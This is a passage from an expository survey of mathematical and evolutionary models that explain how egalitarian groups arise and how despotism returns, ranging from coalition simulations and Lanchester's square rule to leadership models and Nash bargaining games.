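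2. Each bystander has a 50% chance of noticing. One who notices considers helping one of the fighters and, if unwilling, considers the other.
3. The chance of helping a fighter is 5% when affinity is zero. It rises towards 100% for close friends and falls towards zero for enemies.
4. The two sides fight, and the stronger side is more likely to win.
5. Affinity rises by 1 between winners and by 0.5 between fellow losers. It falls by 0.5 between opponents.
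6. All affinities fade towards zero, by about 5% per unit of time.

The simulated individuals do not consider who else is fighting or which side is likely to win. Gavrilets and colleagues chose such simple rules because they doubted that apes or early humans could calculate what they would gain or lose in a fight with many participants.

When two individuals win a fight together, their affinity rises, which makes them more likely to help each other again. If they win together once every 20 units of time and never oppose each other, their affinity settles at around 1, where the gains balance the fading. If they win together once every five units, it settles at around 4. Affinity builds faster in larger groups because each fight has more bystanders. At the start, a fight attracts an average of 0.4 helpers in a group of 10 and 1.4 in a group of 30.

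Gavrilets and colleagues found that scattered help turned suddenly into firm alliances. A small increase in group size, awareness of fights or readiness to help, or slower fading of affinities, could take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. An individual's success then depended mostly on its alliance and only weakly on its own strength. Alliances did not necessarily make the group more equal, because members of a large alliance could do far better than everyone else.

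### When one alliance includes everyone

In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, a single alliance took over only after they added births and deaths. When newcomers started without friends or enemies, a few alliances persisted side by side, much as they do in one chimpanzee community in Uganda. When newcomers inherited most of the friendships and enmities of a parent or role model, the largest alliance kept growing. Its members won more fights, so they had more offspring or imitators, who joined the same alliance. Within several generations it could include the whole group, and strong and weak members then had very similar success.

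Such an alliance can also collapse, because its members still quarrel and each quarrel puts some of them on opposite sides. In some runs the alliance held together while at least one outsider remained, because victories over the outsider kept renewing the members' friendships. It broke up soon after no outsiders remained, and the cycle began again. The group-wide alliance can last only if fights create more goodwill between allies than they destroy between opponents. Larger groups and longer memories also make it more stable.

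Part of the equality comes from the assumption that everyone on the winning side gets an equal share of the benefit, or an equal chance of getting all of it. The simulation can therefore explain how everyone comes to have equally good allies, but not why the strongest winner doesn't keep most of the benefit.

### How much strength numbers add

In the 2008 model, a coalition's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number. Ten members with an average strength of 5 score 5 × 10² = 500. A lone fighter with a strength of 10, the highest possible in the simulation, scores 10. Each side's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both scores, so the lone fighter's chance is 10/510, or about 2%. For even odds, the lone fighter would need a strength of 500, a hundred times the coalition's average.

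If strength grew only in proportion to numbers, the ten would score 50. The loner would win 10/60 of the time, or about 17%, and would need ten times the average member's strength for even odds.

| Members of the coalition | Strength a loner needs under the square rule | Strength a loner needs under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times the average member | 2 times |
| 3 | 9 times | 3 times |
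| 10 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 30 | 900 times | 30 times |

Parity of power therefore depends on how well people fight together as well as on how strong each of them is. In the earlier example, A had a strength of 7 and could defeat B, C and D together, because each of them had a strength of 2, for a total of 6. Under the square rule, the three together score 18, and even two of them score 8, which is more than A's 7.

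The square rule comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who studied combat during the First World War. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, explain where it comes from. Suppose m fighters face n opponents, everyone can attack at once, and a and b are the rates at which individual fighters on the two sides disable opponents. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are attacking it:

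dm/dt = −b × n and dn/dt = −a × m

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × m² − b × n² stays constant during the fight. The side with m fighters wins if a × m² is larger than b × n². The larger side benefits in two ways, since it makes more attacks and each of its members receives fewer.

For example, 100 fighters are evenly matched against 100 equally good opponents. If the 100 can fight half of their opponents first, they win with about 87 survivors, who then defeat the other 50 and finish with about 71. Under the proportional rule, which describes a series of duels, fighting the opponents separately would give no advantage.

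The square rule applies only if all members can reach the enemy and choose their targets. Without weapons, perhaps only three or four attackers can reach one victim, so a coalition of ten unarmed people would be weaker than the rule implies. Spears and arrows let more of them attack together. Terrain also affects how many can attack at once. In 1866 two thousand Sioux warriors surrounded 81 American cavalrymen and killed them all. A year later a thousand warriors attacked a few dozen soldiers and civilians through a narrow ravine, where the men in front blocked those behind. The defenders also had the advantage of new rifles, and the warriors eventually withdrew.

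Johnson and MacKay acknowledge that most recorded battles fit the proportional rule better. They think the square rule suits raids, in which several attackers surprise one or two victims, and a band that turns on a bully is in a similar position. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* reports that a model based on the square rule predicted when wild chimpanzees would approach recorded calls of strangers. Under this model, chimpanzees should enter a contest only when they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to 1. But these were contests between communities, and a chimpanzee might hesitate longer before attacking its own alpha.

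Joining a coalition is also safer when it outnumbers its enemy. Johnson and MacKay calculate that a fighter whose side outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by three to one has a 1 in 3 chance of dying in a fight to the finish under the proportional rule, but about a 1 in 18 chance under the square rule.

### Why a bystander would take the risk

The 2008 model assumes that animals are willing to help and does not explain why they would take even a small risk to do so. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), Gavrilets asked whether natural selection could produce that willingness in animals that gain nothing directly from helping.

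In this model, one individual (the owner) finds some food and a second (the bully) tries to take it. Each compares the other's strength with its own to decide whether to fight. A third individual watches and may help the owner. The helper gets none of the food and may be hurt, so helping never brings an immediate benefit.

It can still bring a benefit later, because individuals compete to leave offspring. Gavrilets assumes that an individual's share of the next generation depends on its resources raised to a power β, divided by the group's total. Suppose β is 2 and the group has three members.

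| What happens | Owner's resources | Helper's resources | Bully's resources | Helper's share of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bully takes 2 units | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16/80 = 20% |
| The helper prevents it | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16/56 = 29% |

The helper has 4 units either way but does better when the bully has less. Helping would be worthwhile even if the helper lost up to about 0.8 units by doing it. If β were 1, so that offspring grew in proportion to resources, the helper's share would be a third in both cases and helping would not benefit the helper. The benefit is also smaller in larger groups, where one bully is a smaller part of the competition.

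Helping evolved in the simulations only when coalitions were extremely effective. Gavrilets calculated a coalition's strength by multiplying the two allies' average strength by their number raised to an exponent. The exponent had to be about 3, compared with 2 in the square rule. Two equally strong allies would then have to fight as well as one individual eight times as strong as either, which seems unlikely for apes. However, the model allows only one helper, and Gavrilets expects that more helpers would strengthen the effect.

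Under favourable conditions, bullying in the simulations became much rarer but did not disappear. Gavrilets suggests that the evolved urge to help victims could have been a basis for compassion and a dislike of inequality. Intrinsic fairness could then have arisen from competition, without relatedness, reputation or returned favours. But the simulated individuals evolved to help only when helping was feasible, so they still judged the bully's strength and stayed out of fights that looked hopeless.

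### Resentment and gossip

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, attribute early human egalitarianism to language. They simulated the 15 males of a band of 30. Each male is indifferent to the welfare of others and has a score that combines his will and ability to dominate with his resentment of being dominated. The score rises from zero at birth to a peak at age 25 and returns to zero at 50.

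A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, which represents how well they can share complaints and agree to defend one another. Suppose the 15 scores add up to 3 and the strongest man scores 0.6. A coalition of the whole group outranks him once the gossip factor exceeds 0.2, since 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. In a typical run, one man was always on top when the factor was below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.35, the group alternated between equality and hierarchy, depending on whether an unusually strong man was in his prime. Above 0.35, the group-wide coalition was permanently in charge.

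This coalition includes the man it is supposed to restrain. Without him, the other 14 have a total of 2.4 and need a gossip factor above 0.25 to defeat him. When the factor is between 0.2 and 0.25, he could still beat them, but he joins them because their joint score with him is higher than his own, though a real bully might prefer to stay in charge.

Calmettes and Weiss also tested what happens when some members let others do the fighting. They gave each possible coalition a random reliability between 0 and 1, and the shift to equality still occurred, at a gossip factor of about 0.18. But the winning coalition always had a reliability above 0.95. The simulation could keep trying coalitions until it found one whose members almost never shirked, so this is a weak test of free-riding.

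Gossip takes time, so Calmettes and Weiss assume that it becomes less effective as a coalition approaches 150 people. When they simulated 1,500 individuals with a steep loss of effectiveness, the population split into about ten coalitions of roughly 150 each. The size limit is therefore built into the model. They point out that the Iroquois Confederation and the tribes of eighteenth-century Montenegro kept an egalitarian ethos in larger populations, and say that different settings could allow for this. Their simulations also suggest that weapons could spread safely only after the shift to equality, whereas Boehm thinks weapons helped cause it.

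### Avoiding a bully without fighting him

People may not need a coalition against bullies they can avoid. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates individuals who visit one another and play a version of the Hawk–Dove game. Two doves get 0.6 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4. When two hawks fight, the higher-ranked one gets a prize and the other gets nothing. The individuals learn from experience whom to visit and how to behave as a guest and as a host.

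If the prize for winning a fight is below 0.4, even the highest-ranked individual does better by yielding to an aggressive opponent. The group settles on a convention that prevents fights, such as hosts giving way and guests taking the larger share. Above 0.4, the top individual starts to fight everyone. If individuals meet at random, the convention collapses when the prize reaches about 0.7, and the group divides into an aggressive upper half and a submissive lower half.

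When individuals can choose whom to visit, the convention survives however large the prize is. They learn to avoid aggressive hosts, so bullies lose the income from visitors. At most about a fifth of the group become bullies. Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on accumulated winnings. Popular hosts grow rich, rise in rank and become aggressive, then lose their visitors and fall in rank again. Over a long period, everyone earns about the same.

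Individuals in this simulation can avoid a bully without organizing resistance or even talking about the bully. This avoidance works much like the freedom of !Kung families to move to another camp. But bullies can still visit whomever they like, and their hosts earn 0.4 each time. Having many visitors would be much less attractive if a bully's visit could leave the host injured or hungry. Foley and colleagues also say that bullies become a bigger problem when people aren't free to change partners. Avoidance also fails to weaken someone whose power doesn't depend on other people's company. When Foley and colleagues kept ranks fixed, the isolated bullies stayed just as strong.

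Small group size alone can also reduce aggression. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies as modeled by the hawk-dove game* (Lin and Schank, 2022) simulated groups that split in two when they reached a maximum size. When that maximum was 12 to 20 members, only 10–12% of individuals were hawks, although the same fighting costs should have led to 50% hawks in one large population. The effect weakened when many of the young moved to other groups, probably because hawks could then keep finding new doves to exploit.

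### Egalitarian groups at war

A ruler who can ignore his subjects' interests in peacetime may still need them to fight neighbouring groups. In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik (2017) simulated wars in which each man fights only if he expects to gain. They represent inequality within a group by β (unrelated to the exponent in Gavrilets's model), the fraction of the remaining resources that each man takes, in order of rank. In a group of 100 men, the lower-ranking half get about 7% of the resources if β is 0.05 and 0.5% if it is 0.1.

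In Pandit and colleagues' model, two groups merge after a war and adopt the winners' level of inequality. Low-ranking men in a despotic group may therefore be better off losing to a more equal group, so they have little reason to defend their own. The egalitarian group can usually count on more of its men. If men could change sides, it could sometimes defeat a very despotic group whose men had twice its total strength, even though the model added up the men's strengths without any extra advantage for numbers.

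When attackers did defeat an egalitarian group, they often gained most by killing or driving out a large share of its men, because so many of them had a claim to the group's resources. Against a despotic group, removing the few men at the top could be enough.

The advantage of egalitarian groups depends on the assumption that leaders cannot force anyone to fight. A king who can execute deserters removes much of his soldiers' leverage. Pandit and colleagues also leave out the costs of war and the attackers' casualties, and they acknowledge that more despotic societies historically overwhelmed less complex neighbours, almost certainly because they were larger and had better technology. Despotic groups may also defend themselves better than this model allows. A summary from NIMBioS, a mathematical biology institute at the University of Tennessee, describes another model by Gavrilets, in which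 dominant individuals take resources from groupmates, but their efforts against other groups benefit everyone in their own group.

### Several possible routes to equality

| Model | What it assumes | How the strong lose their advantage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavrilets and colleagues, 2008 | Winning together makes individuals likelier to help each other | One alliance comes to include everyone | Newcomers inherit friendships, and numbers add a great deal of strength |
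| Gavrilets, 2012 | Bystanders compete with bullies to leave offspring | Bystanders help victims | Small groups and extremely effective coalitions |
| Calmettes and Weiss | Everyone resents being dominated | Gossip unites the group | Good enough language and a group that isn't too large |
| Foley and colleagues | Individuals learn whom to visit | Others avoid bullies | Freedom to choose partners |
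| Lin and Schank | Groups split when they grow too large | Aggressive individuals become rarer | Small groups whose young mostly stay |
| Pandit and colleagues | Men fight only for their own benefit | Low-ranking men don't defend a despotic group | No forced service |

The models disagree about whether large groups favor egalitarianism. In the 2008 model they do, because more bystanders mean more chances to form friendships. In Gavrilets's 2012 model and in Lin and Schank's, small groups favor it more. Each result can hold under its own assumptions, so none is enough by itself to establish how large an egalitarian band should have been.

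Models of this kind can show that selfish individuals could become nearly equal without a ruler or a prior belief in equality, and under what conditions, but they cannot show that this happened. Calmettes and Weiss call theirs a possible scenario, and Gavrilets and colleagues say that only evidence can show whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of the thresholds in their simulations. Gleeson objects that existing explanations all rely on alliances among males, which steers them towards competition as the cause. This criticism applies to the models of gossip and war, both of which simulate only males.

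Intelligence favours equality in two of the models. Better memory and awareness help alliances form in the 2008 simulations, and language does so in Calmettes and Weiss's model. In both, intelligence works by making the weak more powerful, which fits the parity view. In the gossip model, the hierarchy sometimes came back when an unusually strong man reached his prime, although everyone could talk as well as before. This doesn't refute the convergence view, because Calmettes and Weiss assumed from the start that nobody cared about fairness for its own sake.

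The 2008 simulations also included no overwhelmingly strong individual. Strengths ranged from 0 to 10, so even the strongest individual was only about twice as strong as the average and had almost no chance against ten allies. Gavrilets and colleagues suspect that this changed with the first states, because a person who controlled weapons, food and information could be far stronger than anyone else, and the size of a coalition then mattered much less.

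## Mathematical models of the return of despotism

In Sandra Vehrencamp's *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983), a dominant animal takes more and more until the others would do better by leaving, so despotism is limited by how well they could do outside the group.

Suppose an animal breeding alone raises one offspring a year, while two unrelated animals together raise three. A subordinate that leaves has to find a free place to breed.

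| Chance of finding a place | Offspring the subordinate can expect if it leaves | Most the dominant can keep, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The pair is equally productive and equally strong in every row. Only the subordinate's alternative changes.

*Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)* gives real figures of this kind. A pair with one helper raised 1.49 times as many pups as a pair alone. A helper who left could expect 13% of an unaided breeder's success in years without parvovirus, and 42% in years with it, when more territories were open. By Vehrencamp's reasoning, an unrelated helper would need about 9% of the group's offspring to make staying worthwhile in years without parvovirus, and 28% in years with it. A helper related to the pair would accept less, because it also benefits from their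 pups.

Vehrencamp assumed that dominating others does not reduce the dominant's fitness and that subordinates can escape exploitation only by leaving. Summers explains in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* that later models added a "peace incentive", a share that the dominant gives up so that subordinates won't fight for its position. This share grows with the subordinates' chance of winning.

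Evidence from animals suggests that fighting ability often matters more than the option to leave. Nonacs (2019), in *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding*, reports that most recent data fail to support the prediction that subordinates do at least as well as they would alone. Green, Cant and Field (2014), in *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models*, compared 30 ordinary nests of a paper wasp with 30 that a female of another species had taken over. The invader is unrelated to her subordinates, so if dominants let others lay eggs to keep them in the nest, she should have to let them lay more. But she is also stronger, so if the wasps simply compete, she should lay a larger share herself. Invaders laid 96% of the eggs and ordinary dominants 90%, which favours competition, though the difference was no longer statistically significant without one unusual nest. If the subordinates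 had almost nowhere else to go, neither kind of dominant would have needed to let them lay many eggs to keep them.

### Why people would follow a leader

People who can kill a bully together have no obvious reason to accept a despot. A would-be despot could hire an army to force them only once he had a surplus to pay it. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, propose that people first accepted leaders because leaders were useful.

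They simulated 50 patches of land, each able to support about 20 people at first. Everyone inherits four cultural traits from a parent, with occasional random changes:

- whether they want a leader;
- the share of any surplus they would keep if they became leader;
- the largest share they would let a leader keep before moving to another patch;
- how likely they are to move if they live without a leader.

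In each generation, the people on a patch who want a leader follow one chosen at random from among themselves, and the rest stay leaderless. Each group then tries to produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation system. A group of n people succeeds with probability exp(−g × n), where g is how quickly coordination gets harder as the group grows. Powers and Lehmann assume that g is smaller for a group with a leader.

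| Members | With a leader (g = 0.01) | Leaderless, if leaders help a little (g = 0.02) | Leaderless, if leaders help a lot (g = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 14% |
| 40 | 67% | 45% | 2% |
| 80 | 45% | 20% | 0.03% |

The size of the surplus is proportional to the size of the group, so it is easy to estimate when following pays. In a leaderless group of 20 with g = 0.1, each member can expect 14% of a full share. Someone whose leader keeps half can expect 82% of half a share, or 41%. Following pays unless the leader keeps more than about 83% of the surplus. If leaders help only a little, the limit falls to about 18%. (This rough calculation ignores diminishing returns and benefits left over from earlier generations.)

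The simulations followed the same pattern. When leaders helped a lot, people who wanted a leader spread through a leaderless population, even when leaders kept much of the surplus. When leaders helped only a little, the population stayed leaderless.

### How growth removes the alternative

When a leader shares part of the surplus, the patch can support more people. In one run where people could move without penalty, groups grew from about 40 members to about 80 as leadership spread. A larger group produces a larger surplus, which supports a still larger group. This growth stops when coordination fails too often or an extra member adds too little.

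The followers then crowd out anyone who tries to live without a leader on the same patch. Leaving aside competition among the leaderless themselves, a leaderless person has an average of 2 / (1 + 0.03 × F) children, where F is the number of people in the leader's group. With 20 such people the average is 1.25, so a leaderless way of life can spread again. With 80 it is 0.59, and the leaderless die out. (The simulation has only one parent per child, so one child is enough for replacement.)

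Hierarchy therefore collapses if groups stay small. Leadership spread but did not last when the surplus could let a patch support at most 20 more people, and it became permanent when the surplus could support up to 200 more. A greedy leader can also cause hierarchy to collapse while the group is small, since followers who leave take their labour with them and people without a leader can then outcompete those who remain.

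A leader uses what they keep to have more children. We can use the settings of the main simulations to calculate what a leader of 40 people gains and loses by taking more.

| Share the leader keeps | Leader's birth rate before competition | People the patch can support |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 100 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 53 |

A leader who takes four times as much raises their own birth rate by less than half and nearly halves the number of people the patch can support. Whether a leader benefits from taking more depends on how easily followers can leave. When moving carried no risk in the model, followers evolved to abandon greedy leaders, and leaders evolved to share most of the surplus. When one in five people who moved died on the way, followers evolved to tolerate greedier leaders, and leaders kept more of the surplus.

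The leaders who shared did so because each had inherited a fixed tendency to share, not because they calculated what they could get away with. This tendency was common only where followers could leave easily, as the parity view would predict, although an observer might take it for intrinsic fairness.

Powers and Lehmann call even the more despotic outcome voluntary, since tolerant followers have more descendants than those who leave. But someone who stays because leaving carries a 20% risk of death has consented only in a weak sense. Followers also cannot depose a leader. The model represents their ability to resist only as a fixed limit on how much a leader can gain. When Powers and Lehmann raised that limit, leaders kept more, even though the risk of leaving stayed the same.

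### Why leaders might be useful

The 2014 model assumes that leaders make coordination easier. Researchers later tried to derive this by simulating how people reach agreement. In Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, people take turns speaking, and listeners shift towards the speaker's opinion until the group roughly agrees. Agreement takes longer in larger groups, but the time grows more slowly with group size when one person is very persuasive, even if that person is no better informed than the others. Hierarchy fails to evolve when influence brings too large a share of the resources, because everyone then does better by seeking influence and nobody is left to follow.

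In *Playing the political game*, Powers, Perret and Currie (2023) applied the same idea to groups that must agree on how much to spend on punishing freeloaders. Groups averaged 147 members and 91% of people cooperated when influence could evolve to be unequal, compared with 28 members and 14% when the researchers kept everyone's influence equal. But when agreement required opinions to be very close, leaders' preferences dominated and groups often chose bad rules.

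People may also give leaders influence because of their prestige, independently of irrigation or punishment. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* combined a simulation with an experiment measuring how strongly people defer to prestige. In the simulation, deference as strong as that measured in the experiment let a few individuals lead most decisions without coercion. This weakens the assumption that early human groups shared influence equally, but not the claim that nobody in them could give orders.

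### When every other group has a ruler too

Subordinates benefit from leaving only if they have somewhere better to go. In Vehrencamp's model they leave to live alone, but a farmer who flees one chief may end up under another. In *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality*, Perret and Currie (2023) simulated 49 connected groups, each with a dominant who takes as much as possible without driving subordinates to a neighbouring group.

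Suppose people who move lose 2.5% of what they would receive in the new group. If the most generous dominant lets subordinates keep 95% of their surplus, the others can cut this to 92.6% (0.975 × 95%) without losing anyone. Once every group has done so, each can cut it to 90.3%. After 100 such rounds, subordinates keep about 8%. In the simulations, any loss from moving eventually led to almost complete inequality, while moving without loss kept inequality at its lowest starting level. The size of the loss affected only how fast inequality rose. With a loss of 2.5%, inequality took nearly 1,000 updates per dominant to reach its maximum.

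Equally good open land would stop this process. People who moved there would keep everything they produced, so no dominant could take more than 2.5%. The return of despotism therefore depends heavily on when the last good open land fills up.

Perret and Currie also found that random mistakes reduce inequality. A dominant who accidentally takes too little forces the neighbours to match the offer, while one who takes too much soon has to back down. Inequality was lower on average in regions with more groups and more connections between them, where one generous group could affect many others.

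Unequal societies may also have displaced egalitarian ones without persuading them to adopt inequality. *The Spread of Inequality* (Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman, 2011) describes simulations in which unequal access to resources made populations unstable and drove people to migrate, which spread inequality. Stratified societies in the simulations also survived shortages better, because most of the deaths occurred in the lower classes.

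### Weapons, information and food

None of this explains why farmers did not band together against rulers, as foragers did against bullies. Gavrilets and colleagues point to the first rulers' control of weapons, information and food. In terms of their alliance model, this control would make individuals differ far more in fighting strength, and the square rule would no longer apply.

For example, suppose a ruler feeds 20 guards from his granary, and each guard's armour and training make him worth five villagers. Eighty villagers revolt. If everyone can fight at once, the square rule applies, and the guards' strength is 5 × 20² = 2,000 against the villagers' 80² = 6,400, so the villagers win. If the guards hold a narrow gate where only a few can fight at a time, the proportional rule is more accurate. The guards' strength is then 5 × 20 = 100 against the villagers' 80, so the guards win.

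Controlling information could also help the ruler, by keeping villagers from learning who else is ready to revolt or by recording who has paid their taxes. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* found that societies without taxes were very unlikely to adopt writing, while those with taxes were very likely to. States did arise without writing, but much less often.

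Gavrilets and colleagues offer their suggestion as speculation and did not simulate it. It also doesn't explain how one person came to control the granary before having guards. Powers and Lehmann's model provides an explanation, because its leaders control a surplus that followers willingly helped to produce.

### Did benefits or force come first?

Coercive theories explain hierarchy by what rulers gain. The anthropologist Morton Fried, for example, argued in 1967 that elites exploit everyone else and use force when necessary. Such theories do not easily explain how the first despot overcame people who were used to resisting bullies. Voluntary theories, such as the one Elman Service proposed in 1962, explain hierarchy by what followers gain. It is harder to explain this way why a useful manager's position should become hereditary and come with a large share of everyone's harvest. *Energy,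 hierarchy and the origin of inequality* combines the two explanations much as Powers and Lehmann do, with benefits explaining why hierarchy began and coercion explaining why it became so unequal.

Geography cannot easily settle the dispute. In 1970 Robert Carneiro pointed out that early states in Peru arose in narrow valleys that were hard to leave, while the Amazon basin, which had plenty of open land, produced states less readily. The economist Robert Allen similarly argued that the deserts beside the Nile let the pharaohs take a large surplus from farmers. These cases suggest that exit matters, but both kinds of theory predict them. The highlands of Papua New Guinea are harder to explain, because they are crowded and mountainous but never developed large-scale political hierarchies.

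The order of events at a single place would be more informative. If the voluntary theory is right, archaeologists should find shared works such as dams, followed by population growth, and only later palaces, tribute stores or other signs of privilege. If force came first, signs of privilege or armed control should appear before any works that benefited ordinary people. House sizes became more unequal long after farming began, which leaves time for the voluntary sequence but doesn't show whether the first leaders were useful.

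The Purrón Dam in Mexico fits the voluntary theory best among the cases that Powers and Lehmann cite. According to the archaeologist Charles Spencer, a faction that wanted to lead built the dam, the population grew, and the faction then organized many followers to build a larger one. As the system expanded, the elite began trading surpluses for prestige goods. The theory predicts this order, but farming there depended on irrigation, so a faction that controlled the water had leverage from the start. Population growth is also weak evidence that followers were better off in other ways, since health seems to have declined when farming began, even as populations grew.

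Other places fit less well. Perret and Currie note that some archaeologists think the population fell before states arose in the Valley of Oaxaca and lower Mesopotamia. *Morphodynamic Foundations of Sumer* reports continuing uncertainty about when large-scale irrigation became widespread in Sumer, the network of early city-states in southern Mesopotamia. Until archaeologists can date the canals more securely, they cannot tell whether Sumer's rulers gained power by organizing irrigation or took control of canals that farmers had already built.

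## The theory of fair division between equals and unequals

The best theoretical support for the convergence view comes from models in which people learn how to share, without fights, chiefs or coalitions. *Evolution of the Social Contract*, by the philosopher Skyrms, begins with two people who have to divide a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim. Most people would cut it in half, and Skyrms wanted to know why they find this so obvious.

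He uses the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each player demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both players get what they asked for. If they add up to more, neither gets anything. Unlike the ultimatum game, it has no proposer who makes the first offer.

If Jack is sure that Jill will demand 10% of the cake, his best demand is 90%, and if Jill is sure that Jack will demand 90%, her best demand is 10%. Game theorists call such a pair of demands a Nash equilibrium, because neither player could do better by changing only their own demand. Any two demands that add up to the whole cake are an equilibrium, so rationality alone does not favour equal shares. Yet Alexander and Skyrms (1999) point out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that people who play this game in experiments almost always demand half.

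### Greedy and modest players

In the evolutionary version, members of a large population meet at random, and demands that earn more than average become more common as people copy those who do well. Suppose players can demand a third, a half or two thirds. If everyone demands half, a newcomer who demands two thirds gets nothing and one who demands a third gets only a third, so equal division is stable.

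A population split evenly between greedy players, who demand two thirds, and modest ones, who demand a third, is also stable. The modest always get their third. The greedy get two thirds when they meet the modest and nothing when they meet one another, which also averages a third. A fair newcomer, who demands half, succeeds only against the modest and averages a quarter, so fair players die out.

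Alexander and Skyrms simulated the division of ten dimes 100,000 times, starting from random mixtures of demands.

| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

Equal division was the most common result, but more than a third of the populations never reached it.

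The economist Peyton Young showed that a population whose members rarely experiment with random demands will, over a long enough time, spend nearly all of it at equal division, which is harder to upset than the alternatives. But reaching equal division can take very long. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that a population of 10,000 split between demands of 4 and 6 would leave that state only if 1,334 of the players demanding 6 tried demanding 5 at the same time. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) reports that a population in a related model remained split between high and low demands for more than a billion periods.

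### Meeting one's own kind

Fair players do better if they meet one another more often than chance would predict. Suppose that every player has a probability e of meeting their own kind and otherwise meets someone at random. Greedy players, who demand two thirds, can coexist with modest players, who demand one third, only if the greedy succeed half the time, so that both average a third. A fair newcomer, who demands half, also meets a modest player half the time and meets another fair player with probability e. The newcomer therefore averages ½ × (½ + e), which is more than a third if e is above one sixth. Skyrms found that the greedy-modest state virtually disappears when e is 0.2 or more.

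Such meetings can arise when players interact with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 players on a grid, where each played with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 rounds on average.

Equal division spreads from the edge of any cluster of fair players. A greedy player at the edge, who demands 6, earns at most 30, from five modest neighbours. A fair player facing them, who demands 5, earns 35 from five fair neighbours and two modest ones, so players copy the fair demand. When players had new random neighbours each round, only about 70% of runs ended in equal division.

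D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that greedy players have good reason to avoid one another. When only fair players sought out their own kind, with e still at 0.2, the greedy-modest state reappeared. When greedy players also avoided one another, the range of starting mixtures that led to this state grew by about two thirds. This objection matters for the convergence view because greedy players can also use the social skill of recognizing what others are like.

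Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* asks whether a dislike of inequality, and not just equal behaviour, could evolve. Some of his simulated players care only about their own share, while others also dislike any gap between the two shares. Partners play repeatedly and learn what to demand, and the type that collects more of the good spreads. Under a broad range of assumptions, the players who dislike inequality take over completely. Caring about fairness for its own sake can therefore get a player more of the good, even against selfish opponents. The model assumes, however, that both players get nothing if they fail to agree.

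### When failure hurts one side less

In 1950 Nash looked for a division that would satisfy a few reasonable conditions, including that nothing goes to waste and that people in identical positions get identical shares. He proved that only one rule meets them all. As LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, explain, the rule is to choose the division that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

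Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement points. If they are dividing 10 units and value each unit equally, each party gets its disagreement point and they split the rest equally.

| If bargaining fails | Disagreement points | Left to split | Division of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 0 and 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| The first party keeps 4 anyway | 4 and 0 | 6 | 7 and 3 |
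| The first party costs the second 4 | 0 and −4 | 14 | 7 and 3 |
| Each costs the other 4 | −4 and −4 | 18 | 5 and 5 |

In the second row, a division of 7 and 3 leaves each party 3 better off than if they had failed to agree, so the product of their gains is 9. An equal division would give gains of 1 and 5, with a product of 5. The third row shows that a threat can be worth as much as an outside option, provided that the other side believes it and that carrying it out does not hurt the party making it. In the last row, the second party can do equal harm in return, which restores the equal division even if doing that harm would gain it nothing.

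If the first party could keep all 10 by itself, there would be nothing left to split and it would have no reason to agree to anything.

Nash assumed two rational bargainers, but Young proved that populations who learn from experience also tend towards Nash's division in the long run. This considerably weakens the case for convergence on equal shares, because the theory predicts them only between equals. It predicts that unequal players will get unequal shares, even if they are just as intelligent and no more selfish.

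### Unfair norms between groups

Equal power may be necessary for lasting fairness, but it isn't sufficient, because unequal shares can become the norm even between equally powerful groups. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, describes a population of "greens" and "yellows" who can demand 3, 5 or 7 out of 10. Within a single group, demanding 5 has an advantage because it is the only demand that wastes nothing when everyone makes it. But nothing is wasted either if greens always demand 7 from yellows and yellows always demand 3 from greens. A yellow who asks for more gets nothing, so no yellow can do better by changing demands alone. Axtell and colleagues found that such classes could arise by chance from meaningless labels.

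Differences in power make unfair norms more likely. *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor, 2016) uses the example of academics dividing the work and credit for a joint project. A failed project may hardly matter to a professor but could end a graduate student's career. Suppose failure leaves the professor with 2 and the student with nothing. Settling for 3 then gains the professor only 1 but the student 3. Students therefore learn to make low demands sooner than professors do, and professors learn they can demand 7.

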